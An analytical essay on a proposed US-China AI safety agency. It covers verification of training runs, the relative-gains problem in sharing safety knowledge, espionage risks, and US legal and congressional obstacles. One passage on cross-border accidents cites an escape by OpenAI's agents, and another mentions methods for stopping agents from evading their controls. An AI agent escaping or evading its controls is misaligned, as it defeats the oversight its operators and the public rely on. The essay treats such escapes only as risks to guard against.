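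Baker and colleagues want a pass-or-fail result, the AI equivalent of weighing a truck leaving a missile site. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which led the study by Harack and colleagues, likewise says an ideal scheme would demonstrate compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe. But guards at the exit would not be enough for AI, because a trained model fits on a few disks, while a missile is large and has to be driven through the gate.

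### What each side would have to open

Beijing would have to list its large groups of chips, including the military's, and let inspectors follow production at Chinese chip factories. A complete list would include smuggled Nvidia chips, so Washington would probably have to promise not to punish their owners or use the list to tighten export controls. Otherwise, Beijing would have a strong reason to hide the chips that inspectors most needed to find.

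Chinese law is another obstacle. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval, and a 2024 revision of the state secrets law widened the range of government information that officials must protect. Beijing could pass an exception for an AI agency, but officials who feared blame for a leak might interpret it narrowly.

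A dispute over company accounts suggests that Beijing can relax its secrecy when it has enough to gain. For more than a decade, China cited secrecy to keep American regulators from fully inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020, Congress threatened to remove those companies from American stock exchanges. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and by December the American regulator said it had obtained complete access for the first time. The inspections took place in Hong Kong and covered commercial records. Military data centres would be far more sensitive, and the Wuhan inquiry shows that Beijing may allow much less when the findings could embarrass the Party.

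The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow less physical access at sensitive sites and use more automated monitoring instead. Both militaries would find that easier to accept, but each would suspect the other of hiding a secret project where access was most limited.

American companies would worry most about revealing their algorithms, which Anthropic credits with much of its recent progress. A company would have to show inspectors its training code and data for each run that needed approval. But those runs would be small by current standards and could use only methods from an approved list, which would limit what inspectors learned. Companies would have more to protect in the data centres that ran their existing frontier models.

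A rule that companies test each frontier model before release is milder than a ban on large training runs, but it could require more intrusive checks. Inspectors enforcing the ban need to establish only that no such run took place, while those enforcing the testing rule would have to confirm that the company tested the same model it later sold. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried one solution with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology group, by running safety tests on hardware designed to let two parties combine confidential information without showing it to each other. This could work between rivals if both trusted the hardware. American companies would also need to know whether the law could force them to admit foreign inspectors.

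### Cheap first steps

The two governments could begin by exchanging the locations and approximate capacity of their largest data centres. Most are already visible in satellite images, so each government would reveal little. Each could also compare the other's list with its own intelligence, and the omission of a known site would be an early warning of bad faith. The governments could keep the lists confidential and leave military sites for later.

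They could also notify each other before very large training runs, which Scher and colleagues suggest as an early measure. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give notice of long-range missile launches, which anyone with the right satellites can see. Training runs are harder to observe, so notice of them would depend more on trust. Companies might also fear that the notices would reveal their product plans, though reporting only the approximate size and month of each run would reduce that concern.

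An incident hotline would cost little, but it would help the United States and China explain accidents more than check each other's compliance. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a proposal by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University for a military hotline devoted to AI. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing military hotline, because Chinese officials did not answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. A regular exchange of routine data would at least show each side whether the other was staffing the line.

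Video checks on exported chips would be cheap and would give inspectors useful practice. But they would apply mainly to Chinese buyers of American hardware, so China would have little reason to accept them unless it got more chips in return.

Joint experiments with monitoring equipment look most promising to me on cost and fairness, but they would need each government's consent.

In 1988, American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear test in Kazakhstan and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. Two years later, both countries ratified their 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests. American and Chinese engineers could run a similar joint experiment without either side having to expose a frontier model. They could build simple power sensors and network taps to a published design, install them on a small group of ordinary chips, and invite each other's experts to try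 to defeat them.

The money needed at first is small. Baker and colleagues mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one of the main lines of research, about the price of 140 H100s. A third country could host the work. tomsmilton argues in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that Britain should invest in the field.

China could take part in such experiments before anyone decided who would found an agency. If the allies designed the equipment alone, Chinese engineers would have to examine every component for hidden functions before Beijing could accept it, and they might well ask to restart the design.

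## Whether sharing safety knowledge would strengthen a rival

An agency's inspections would mostly reveal what a country already has, but the agency would also spread safety knowledge that some members lacked, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities or stop an AI agent from evading its controls. American officials might accept that sharing this knowledge made everyone safer and still object if Chinese developers learned more from it than American developers did.

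### Grieco's formula

Political scientists call this a problem of relative gains, meaning how much one state benefits from cooperation compared with its rival. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco argued that a state may turn down an agreement that would benefit it because its partner would gain more. No higher authority protects states from each other, so the partner could use those gains in a later conflict. Grieco later studied trade rules agreed in 1979 and found that the European Community resisted some that would have benefited it, because it expected the United States to benefit more.

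He expressed the idea as a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state minds the gap between them. The state accepts the deal if U, the deal's overall value to it, is above zero. When the partner gains more, the state accepts only if k is less than V/(W − V).

Suppose sharing testing methods is worth 4 to the United States and 6 to China. U is then 4 − 2k, so Washington accepts if k is below 2. If the two countries instead share a technique that also makes models more capable, the gains might be 2 and 6. U is then 2 − 4k, and Washington accepts only if k is below 0.5. China gains more than the United States in both cases, so it would accept either deal.

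A side payment changes the result:

| Deal | American gain | Chinese gain | Washington accepts if k is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing methods | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| A technique that also raises capability | 2 | 6 | 0.5 |
| The same technique, with China giving the United States something worth 1 | 3 | 5 | 1.5 |
| The same technique, with the United States giving China something worth 1 | 1 | 7 | 0.17 |

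In the last row, the United States might offer China access to better chips. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. The formula gives one reason to be wary of such a deal, but the deal could still be worthwhile if the commitments were valuable enough to the United States.

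### When the gap matters

Nobody can measure k, but political scientists have argued about what makes it larger or smaller. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal 1991) showed that relative gains can obstruct cooperation between two states but matter much less when there are more. For example, a country might compare itself with the average of nine others. If it gains 2 from a deal and one of the nine gains 6, the nine gain only about 0.7 on average. The country gains more than that average, so it would accept the deal however large k was.

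Snidal's result does little to reassure the United States, which worries far more about China than about the other countries in an AI agency. It is more relevant to countries such as Japan or Britain, which could fall behind several competitors if they refused to take part.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern for relative gains to the constraints they face. In his model, a state worries about a rival's extra gains when the rival could turn them into force and the losses from fighting would be low enough to make it a realistic choice. In a 2024 blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, a political scientist draws the lesson that scholars should explain a state's concern for relative gains rather than assume it.

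In an AI agency, how much a government worries about a rival's gains depends on the topic. War between the United States and China would be ruinous, so both should worry less about the other making small gains. But cyberattacks cost little and governments carry them out in peacetime, so the United States would reasonably worry more about sharing a method for finding software flaws than about sharing a form for reporting accidents.

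Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated these points in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco thought Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. He found Powell's model constructive but said it left out other reasons to care about a rival's gains. With AI, one such reason might be commercial influence, which a country can use without threatening anyone.

### How safety work makes models more capable

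Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known example of safety research that also improved capability. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI follow human intentions, but it made chatbots far more useful. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters.

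Testing can have a similar effect. Evaluators try to get a model's best performance, because a weak result might only mean that they prompted it badly. In 2022, researchers found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question raised one model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 18% to 79%. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that some developers now build this instruction into their systems. They add that a good test for a dangerous ability could also help someone develop that ability, by showing whether each new version was an improvement.

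A safety technique could help a rival's army even if it added no new capabilities to a model. Commanders are reluctant to use a system that might disobey them, so better methods of control would let them use AI more widely.

Sharing safety knowledge through the agency would strengthen China only if it taught China something it couldn't learn otherwise. Much safety research is already public. Bucknall and colleagues found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often wrote AI safety papers with Americans, and it was still first in their latest complete figures. Britain's software for running AI tests, Inspect, is free to download, so sharing it through an agency would give Chinese laboratories almost nothing they couldn't already get.

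### Which topics are safest to share

Bucknall and colleagues identify four dangers in working with a rival. The work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They conclude that verification methods and common protocols are easier areas for cooperation than shared infrastructure and evaluations. They do not rank the six topics below, but their four dangers suggest roughly this order, from the safest to the riskiest:

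| Topic | What members could share | What they should hold back | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | A common definition, what happened and how the developer stopped it | Details that would let someone repeat an attack | Low |
| Verification tools | Published designs and the results of attempts to break them | The security arrangements of working data centres | Low |
| Security of model weights | Standards for protecting weights and ways to confirm that a company meets them | A company's actual defences and their weaknesses | Low for standards, high for details |
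| Evaluation methods | How to organise testers, make results reliable and check for false or biased answers | Ways to draw out dangerous abilities | Moderate |
| Safeguards against biological misuse | The kinds of request a model should refuse and rules for screening DNA orders | Expert knowledge that would help someone make a weapon | Moderate to high |
| Alignment techniques, which make AI act as its developers intend | Published research and examples of failure | Unpublished training methods | High |

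The safest topics are not always the easiest to agree on. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments, companies and legal experts. It found strong overlap on making AI reliable and telling users how it works, and moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Overlap was weak on disclosing information, which incident reports require. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and President Biden's executive order, an important part of the American evidence, is no longer in force.

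The US-China incident channel has so far avoided this problem because its details are still open. EconoTimes reported that public statements did not specify who would staff it.

Verification tools do little to improve a model, since they mostly confirm claims a developer has already made. Designing the tools together need not expose secrets, although using them for inspections can. The main danger of joint design is that one side might hide a flaw that would let it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. This would make a flaw harder to hide, though a skilled intelligence agency might still manage it.

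Better standards for protecting model weights could benefit the United States more than China, because American companies have more valuable models to steal. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Chinese companies worry about theft too. A report by Tencent, for instance, discusses how to stop model information from leaking inside an organisation. The standards would matter less for Chinese models whose developers intend to publish the weights.

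Whether sharing evaluation methods would help a rival depends largely on the level of detail. Singer thinks the two countries could discuss how to organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. He would not let them share specialist biological knowledge or the prompts they use to make models reveal sensitive data. Giving a rival direct access to a model is riskier still. According to Semafor, The New York Times reported that Anthropic had refused to let a Chinese think tank use Mythos.

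Evaluations of AI models' hacking skills are especially hard to share. Werbach (2025) points out in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that many dangerous uses of AI, including finding unknown software flaws, are also valuable to armies and spies, and neither country is likely to give them up. A detailed test of a model's hacking skill could reveal what its government knows about attacking networks.

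China already has many expert biologists, so it would gain little military advantage from American advice on preventing biological misuse. The greater danger is that a terrorist might obtain information the two governments had shared. Even if Washington did not mind Beijing having the information, an agency could reduce this danger by restricting who saw it.

### What the nuclear locks showed

In the early 1960s, the United States shared the basic designs of permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These locks prevent anyone without the right code from setting off a nuclear weapon. Washington had a selfish reason to help, because a Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have killed Americans and started a war.

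In *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that whether states share a nuclear safety technology depends on its complexity as well as on politics. Early locks on nuclear weapons were simple enough for Americans to explain without revealing much about the weapons themselves. Engineers built later locks deep into the warhead, so explaining them would have revealed more of its design.

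Washington did not share such locks with China in the 1990s. After 2001, it helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons with equipment such as night-vision goggles, but Pakistani officials feared that American locks might contain a hidden switch that could disable the weapons. Chinese companies would be similarly suspicious of American software for controlling AI agents.

American experts could easily explain some AI safeguards without revealing how they train their models. For example, they could recommend that two people approve any transfer of model weights, or that an agent ask a human before it deletes files. Alignment techniques are harder to share, because another laboratory might need the original code and months of help to use them properly.

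The precedent is also limited because a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, whereas some AI safety techniques make a model better at its tasks. But locks had some military use, since a government that trusted them could station weapons closer to the front.

### Spies and stalling

Opponents of cooperation can point to a long history of spying through international organisations. In 1978, the FBI arrested two Soviet employees of the UN Secretariat who had been buying navy secrets, and a jury convicted them both. An AI agency's staff would be attractive recruits for intelligence services, and some might already be intelligence officers when they joined.

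Chinese staff could also find it hard to refuse a request from Beijing. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support the country's intelligence work. In 2018, Chinese authorities detained Meng Hongwei, then president of Interpol, during a visit home. A court later jailed him for bribery. An oath of loyalty to an agency would offer little protection to an employee with family in China.

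Sceptics also expect Beijing to use cooperation to acquire technology. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* attributes much of the growth of China's nuclear industry to systematic acquisition of foreign technology. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor in May 2026 that an AI dialogue with China would probably involve intellectual property theft.

However, spies can already steal from AI companies without an international agency. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with taking confidential files about its AI systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. An agency would add to this risk mainly if its staff could see similar files.

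Careful design could keep most secrets from rivals. National teams could run the agency's tests on their own companies' models and send it only the scores. For closed models, the agency would then have to choose between trusting the scores and sending in inspectors who might learn the companies' secrets.

The agency could also limit access by subject. When the IAEA examined Libya's nuclear weapon designs in 2004, it relied on experts from countries that already had the bomb. A similar rule could keep dangerous biological information from most members of an AI agency. But it would not protect American commercial secrets from China, which would be among the most technically advanced members.

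Talks could help a rival even if nobody revealed a secret. Singer says the 2024 meeting in Geneva failed partly because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Beijing could prolong such talks, hoping Washington would delay new restrictions to avoid disrupting the talks.

The chip controls Washington announced just before the Shenzhen meeting suggest this would not always work. Delay could also benefit the United States if its developers were moving faster. Both sides could guard against stalling by giving each working group a narrow task and a deadline, and by continuing to make their own policy in the meantime.

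### A rival's accident harms everyone

The main reply to the sceptics is that some accidents would cross borders. Singer writes that people could misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether its developers were in San Francisco or Shenzhen. Accidents can spread too, as the escape of OpenAI's agents showed. If American advice prevented a similar escape by a Chinese agent, it would also protect Americans.

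Lieshout (1992) gives a theoretical basis for this reply in *Neo-institutional realism*. He objects that Grieco neglects what would happen without an agreement. A state may dislike an alliance that benefits its partner more, but it will still join if a common enemy would otherwise destroy it.

The formula can include this danger. If sharing the technique worth 2 to the United States and 6 to China also prevented accidents that would do 4 units of harm to each country, the total gains would be 6 and 10. The gap would still be 4, but Washington would accept if k were below 1.5, compared with 0.5 before.

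This calculation assumes that both countries would suffer equally. A Chinese military system that failed during an exercise might harm only China, and some Americans would see that as an advantage. The case for sharing safety knowledge is much stronger when the danger is a pandemic or an AI agent that spreads across the internet, because either could harm both countries.

Sharing safety knowledge also has to reduce the danger. A Chinese laboratory might ignore the advice, or treat it as permission to build more dangerous systems sooner. Members would therefore do better to pair shared safeguards with a commitment to use them, and the incident reports could help members check whether the safeguards were working.

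### What happens if the American lead shrinks

In May 2026, while discussing the planned AI talks, Bessent said that the United States was still "the undisputed leader in the world" in AI. His claim fits Anthropic's argument for negotiating from a lead. A leader can share some knowledge without much risk that its rival will overtake it as a result. It can also choose what to offer, and its rival has a reason to listen.

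Lieshout's account suggests that the argument would weaken as China caught up. He expects states to become more sensitive to relative gains as their power becomes more equal, because even a small gain for one could then threaten the other. American models are only months ahead in most comparisons, so if he is right, this sensitivity may already be rising.

But a smaller lead also leaves American experts with less to teach and more to learn. Suppose an exchange is worth 2 to the United States and 6 to China while China is well behind. The gains might be 3 and 5 once China has caught up halfway, and 4 and 4 once the two countries are equal. Washington would accept the first exchange only if k, the weight it puts on the gap in benefits, was below 0.5, and the second only if k was below 1.5. It would accept the third whatever the value of k, because both countries would benefit equally. A shrinking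 lead therefore makes an exchange of knowledge harder only if k grows faster than the gap in benefits closes.

The gap in testing already seems to have narrowed. Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the Shanghai AI Laboratory's results on extreme risks similar to his company's. This similarity makes a one-sided transfer of knowledge less likely, at least for the methods that both laboratories use.

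The Cold War also gives reason to doubt that a large lead is necessary. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb when the Baruch Plan failed, while the 1972 missile agreements came after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles. Those agreements limited weapons rather than sharing knowledge, but the Soviet Union accepted them once doing so no longer meant staying behind.

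A leading state may also see little need to cooperate, and Lieshout expects it to lose interest in dealing with another state as its lead grows. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On that reasoning, Washington's lead makes it confident enough to talk but unwilling to accept limits.

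If Washington expects its lead to shrink, it has a reason to agree early on rules for sharing safety knowledge. A rule that every member must report serious incidents and explain its safeguards might burden the United States more at first. If Chinese developers later moved ahead, the same rule would help Americans learn about the most dangerous systems. Beijing would have less reason to accept such a rule once it was ahead.

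China could be a founding member of an agency without receiving everything the allies shared among themselves. The Five Eyes countries exchange more intelligence with each other than with their other partners, even those in NATO. The agency's charter could require all members to share incident reports and the results of common tests, while governments or companies could share unpublished alignment techniques through separate agreements. Beijing would probably object if it paid full dues for limited access, so the founders would need to apply the same restrictions to every member and let China keep comparable secrets.

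## What American law and politics would allow

Any agency that included the United States would need an American president who could join it and make American companies comply. A president can sign an agreement with China fairly easily, but would usually need Congress to bind the companies and to make the agreement last beyond the next election.

### Three ways to join

The Constitution lets the president make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present agree, which means 67 if all 100 vote. Neither party has held that many seats since the mid-1960s, so a treaty needs support from both. The president can instead submit an agreement to both houses as a bill, which needs a majority in each and, in practice, usually 60 senators to end debate. The president can also sign an executive agreement without Congress.

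| Route | Precedent | What it could bind | How a successor could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The IAEA's statute, 1957 | The country, on almost anything the Constitution allows, though limits on companies would normally need a separate law | Probably by giving notice, without asking the Senate |
| Agreement approved by both houses | The International Monetary Fund in 1945, the World Trade Organization in 1994 | Much the same, and one bill can also contain the rules for companies | By giving notice, but the rules for companies stay in force until Congress repeals them |
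| Executive agreement | The Paris climate agreement, 2016 | The government, on matters where existing law already lets it act | With a signature |

Treaties are less durable than they may seem, because presidents have left them without a Senate vote. Trump left the 1987 missile treaty this way in 2019. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, senators sued, and in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court declined to rule on whether he could. Under 22 U.S.C. § 1928f, passed in 2023, a president needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a new law to withdraw from NATO. No court has tested that law, but Congress could pass a similar one for a treaty creating an AI agency.

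Executive agreements are even weaker. The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Beijing would reasonably expect a similar promise on AI to last about one presidential term.

A president cannot make some commitments alone. Under 22 U.S.C. § 2573, only a treaty or an act of Congress can oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way, and a training cap that covered the Pentagon would probably be such a limit. A president also has no clear power to cap training runs by private companies. The export controls that Washington used against Anthropic in June 2026 reach further than many people expected, but they concern foreigners' access to a model, so a company that kept its model in the United States could go on training.

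Tightening the rules later would raise another problem. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that decisions the Montreal Protocol's members made after ratification were not automatically enforceable in American courts. So if an AI agency voted to lower its training limit, American companies might be free to ignore the vote unless Congress had already told a federal regulator to apply such changes.

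### Export controls and deemed exports

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. § 4801) counts the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. Lawyers call this a "deemed export", and 15 CFR § 734.13 treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Under § 734.15, letting a foreigner inspect equipment counts as a release if the inspection reveals controlled technology. Letting a Chinese inspector walk through a data centre in Virginia might therefore require a licence, even if the inspector were on the agency's own staff.

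US export controls do not cover most published material, so the two countries could freely discuss open research and monitoring equipment built to a public design. The Commerce Department could write an exception for the rest, as it already has for inspectors from the IAEA and the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation (15 CFR § 740.11). A president could remove this obstacle without Congress.

Deemed-export rules would also apply to an allies-first coalition, but British or Japanese citizens need licences for far fewer technologies. For military technology, Section 902 of a 1990 law (Public Law 101-246) suspends arms export licences for China, and the president can lift the suspension only by reporting to Congress, for example that lifting it is in the national interest.

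### The Wolf Amendment

The Wolf Amendment, the best-known American restriction on working with China, is narrower than its reputation suggests. It stops NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies. According to Case Western Reserve University's *NASA Restrictions on Bilateral Activities with China*, this rules out even joint papers between researchers with NASA grants and colleagues at Chinese universities. Congress first passed the amendment in 2011 and renews it in annual spending laws, most recently in January 2026 as section 526 of Public Law 119-74, according to Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates*.

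The amendment matters for AI because it also covers the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Michael Kratsios runs. The Washington Times (2025) describes the ban on that office as applying to space matters, but the 2011 text, section 1340 of Public Law 112-10, does not limit it to space. In October 2011, Congress's auditors found that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on a dialogue with Chinese officials about innovation. The Justice Department had argued that the Constitution did not let Congress stop the president's chosen diplomats from talking to a foreign government. The law allows exceptions if the office certifies, after consulting the FBI, that no sensitive technology would reach China.

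These limits do not apply to Treasury, State or Commerce. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, can lead talks with China, and CAISI, the testing centre in the Commerce Department, could run joint tests with a Chinese laboratory. The ban covers only bilateral work, so it would hamper a US-China core more than an agency with many members. However, Congress could extend the ban. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Stop letting China exploit NASA research* (June 2026) urged Congress to strengthen it, and adding the Commerce Department to the list would prevent any joint tests.

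### Letting inspectors into private data centres

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. Closely regulated industries are an exception, but in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Court noted that it had recognised only four, including gun dealing and mining. A treaty cannot remove this protection, because under *Reid v. Covert* (1957) the Constitution overrides international agreements.

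Congress has solved the problem once, for chemical plants. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions, one of which required warrants. The implementing law of 1998 set up a procedure, in 22 U.S.C. § 6725, that works roughly like this:

1. The government asks the owner for consent, which most owners give.
2. If the owner refuses a routine visit, the government asks a judge for an administrative warrant. It has to show that it chose the site under a proper inspection scheme, but it need not suspect a crime.
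3. For a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal search warrant and must show probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a violation.

American officials escort the foreign inspectors. Under § 6723, the president must give great weight to any risk to national security or the economy when deciding whether to reject an individual inspector. If an inspector leaks a company's secrets, the company can claim compensation from the US government under § 6712.

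An AI law could borrow most of this, and routine visits to declared data centres should work. Challenge inspections would be harder, because the evidence for probable cause might come from spies, who would not want to show it to a judge. A company could also delete a model while the government waited for a warrant, whereas traces of a nerve agent are much harder to remove. Congress could require operators to keep tamper-proof records, so that deleting a model would itself reveal a violation.

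The Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it gives them away. Federal employees can also go to prison under 18 U.S.C. § 1905 for disclosing business secrets without legal authority. CAISI therefore could not pass a developer's confidential test results to an international agency unless the developer agreed or the law allowed it.

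All of this would apply equally to inspectors from Britain or Japan. Companies might be more willing to consent to inspections by an allies-first coalition, but the coalition would need much the same law to deal with any company that refused.

Passing such laws also takes time. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 and did not pass an implementing law until October 1998. It signed its Additional Protocol with the IAEA in 1998 and brought it into force in 2009.

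### Paying for an agency

Only Congress can provide the money for American dues. Laws of 1990 and 1994, printed as notes to 22 U.S.C. § 287e, stop American funding for UN agencies that admit Palestine as a full member state. UNESCO did so in 2011 and lost more than a fifth of its budget. An AI agency inside the UN system could lose American funding in the same way, and China, which recognises Palestine, might well vote to admit it. An agency outside the UN would avoid the funding ban, whether or not China belonged.

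### The administration's case against global governance

At the Security Council in September 2025, Kratsios rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). Axios (2025) concluded that the United States might stay out of any global agreement on handling AI disasters. Kratsios repeated his position at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, arguing that AI could not lead to a brighter future if it was "subject to bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

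At the UN in September 2026, Trump compared people who warn about AI with people who had warned about global warming, and argued that whoever masters the technology first wins (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). Ten days before the speech, Amodei had called for a slowdown. According to Roytburg, Trump responded by calling the existential threat a "hoax" and writing that the only safeguard AI needed was a president with a "high IQ".

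The administration's comparison with global warming does not help its case, because the planet has warmed. The administration has better arguments. In its July 2025 action plan, it accused China of influencing the rules and codes of conduct that international bodies propose, as Just Security notes. An American government that believes this has good reason to distrust an agency in which other countries could outvote it. Rules written by a large organisation may also be out of date by the time they take effect. But a narrow agency with an American veto would meet most of these objections, which concern voting rules and speed.

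On January 7, 2026, Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations and agreements, 31 of them connected to the UN. They included the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved as a treaty, and he did not ask the Senate before leaving it. The United States stayed in the International Telecommunication Union, and officials said they wanted to focus on UN standard-setting bodies where it competes with China. So Washington will still belong to a technical organisation with China if it thinks its absence would let Beijing write the standards. WAICO might eventually give it the same reason to join an AI organisation that includes China.

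Trump's dialogue with Xi is consistent with this record. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) appeared the same week that Trump attacked globalist schemes. China cannot outvote the United States in a channel between two governments, and such a channel costs almost nothing and needs no approval from Congress. Trump also told the UN that "we have to be careful" with AI. Werbach had argued in November 2025 that the administration's hostility to global governance left room for working with China on frontier safety, and the dialogue so far supports his argument. He also expected China's influence inside international organisations to grow as the United States withdrew, though the organisations might come to matter less.

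### Where Congress stands

Support for an agreement with China comes mostly from Democrats. Before the September summit, 17 Democratic senators asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on standards for developing and testing frontier AI, with technical verification. They wrote that cooperation would need many countries, but that "it must start with serious engagement by your administration and China" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*). Their position is close to the case for a US-China core. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development (IANS, *US senators seek AI safety pact with China*, 2026).

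Twenty-nine House Democrats wrote to the secretaries of state and the Treasury on September 18, asking for shared "red lines", a crisis channel, talks between researchers, and steps to keep advanced AI from spreading to third parties (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). One of them, Yassamin Ansari, had also circulated a letter asking Trump to lead an international effort on AI rules (Gold, *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*, 2026).

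Not all Republicans are opposed. Senator James Lankford told Semafor in May that he supported talks "just so there is some kind of international agreement", while the Democrat Richard Blumenthal was wary of them. After the September summit, the Republican Steve Daines praised Trump and Xi for working constructively, and the Democrat Ron Wyden accused Trump of "giving away the store", according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026). Wyden was talking mainly about trade, but the exchange suggests that Trump might win more Republican support for a deal with China than a Democratic president could, while losing some Democrats.

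Even if all 17 senators who signed the letter voted for a treaty, he would still need 50 more votes.

Chips are the hardest part. IANS's *US lawmakers urge Trump to press China on detained Americans, AI chips* (2026) describes lawmakers pressing Trump before his summit with Xi to restrict Beijing's access to advanced AI chips. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats, led by Charles Schumer, pressing him over his dealings with Xi during the debate over export controls. Beijing would probably ask for chips in return for any serious limit on its developers. Members of Congress who want both an agreement and tighter controls would then have to decide which they want more.

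Most legislation about China favours competition. Zhang (2026), in *L.E.A.D. Legislative Brief*, found that bills mentioning China made up a larger share of all bills in the second half of 2025 than in the first, and that the defence act for 2026 made long-term competition with China part of US law. In September 2026, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

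### The House chairmen's report on Chinese models

On November 20, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of New York and John Moolenaar of Michigan, published the results of a seven-month investigation, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026).

The investigators looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. These companies used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The chairmen accept that the models spread because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. In House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress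 later spent $5 billion to replace. They think AI will be harder to remove, because a company can download a model, rename it and build it into other products.

They also argue that Beijing is deliberately building dependence, and that Chinese developers made much of their progress by copying American models. As a warning, they cite attacks on several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

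The chairmen recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, building American alternatives, and setting lasting rules with allies. Negotiating with China is not one of their main headings, but their evidence could support it, because only Beijing can tell Chinese developers not to publish their next model.

### What voters might accept

Polls give mostly indirect evidence of what the American public would accept. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, and 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. An agreement that bound both the United States and China could satisfy both wishes, but only if the United States kept its lead. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found the same year that 53% of Americans favoured friendly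 cooperation and engagement with China, up from 40% in 2024.

People who like the idea of a safety agreement with China might still oppose Chinese inspectors in an American data centre, especially after opponents ran advertisements about them. Voters also seldom choose a senator because of a treaty, so a few determined opponents in the Senate may matter more than a national majority that mildly supports the agreement.

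### What a president could do without Congress

| Obstacle | Who can remove it | Does it also bind an allies-first coalition? |
|---|---|---|
| Official rejection of global governance | The president | Yes |
| Deemed-export rules | The president, through the Commerce Department | Yes, but more lightly |
| Wolf Amendment | Congress, though the president can use other departments or seek an exception | No |
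| Suspension of arms exports to China | The president, by reporting to Congress | No |
| Dues | Congress | Yes |
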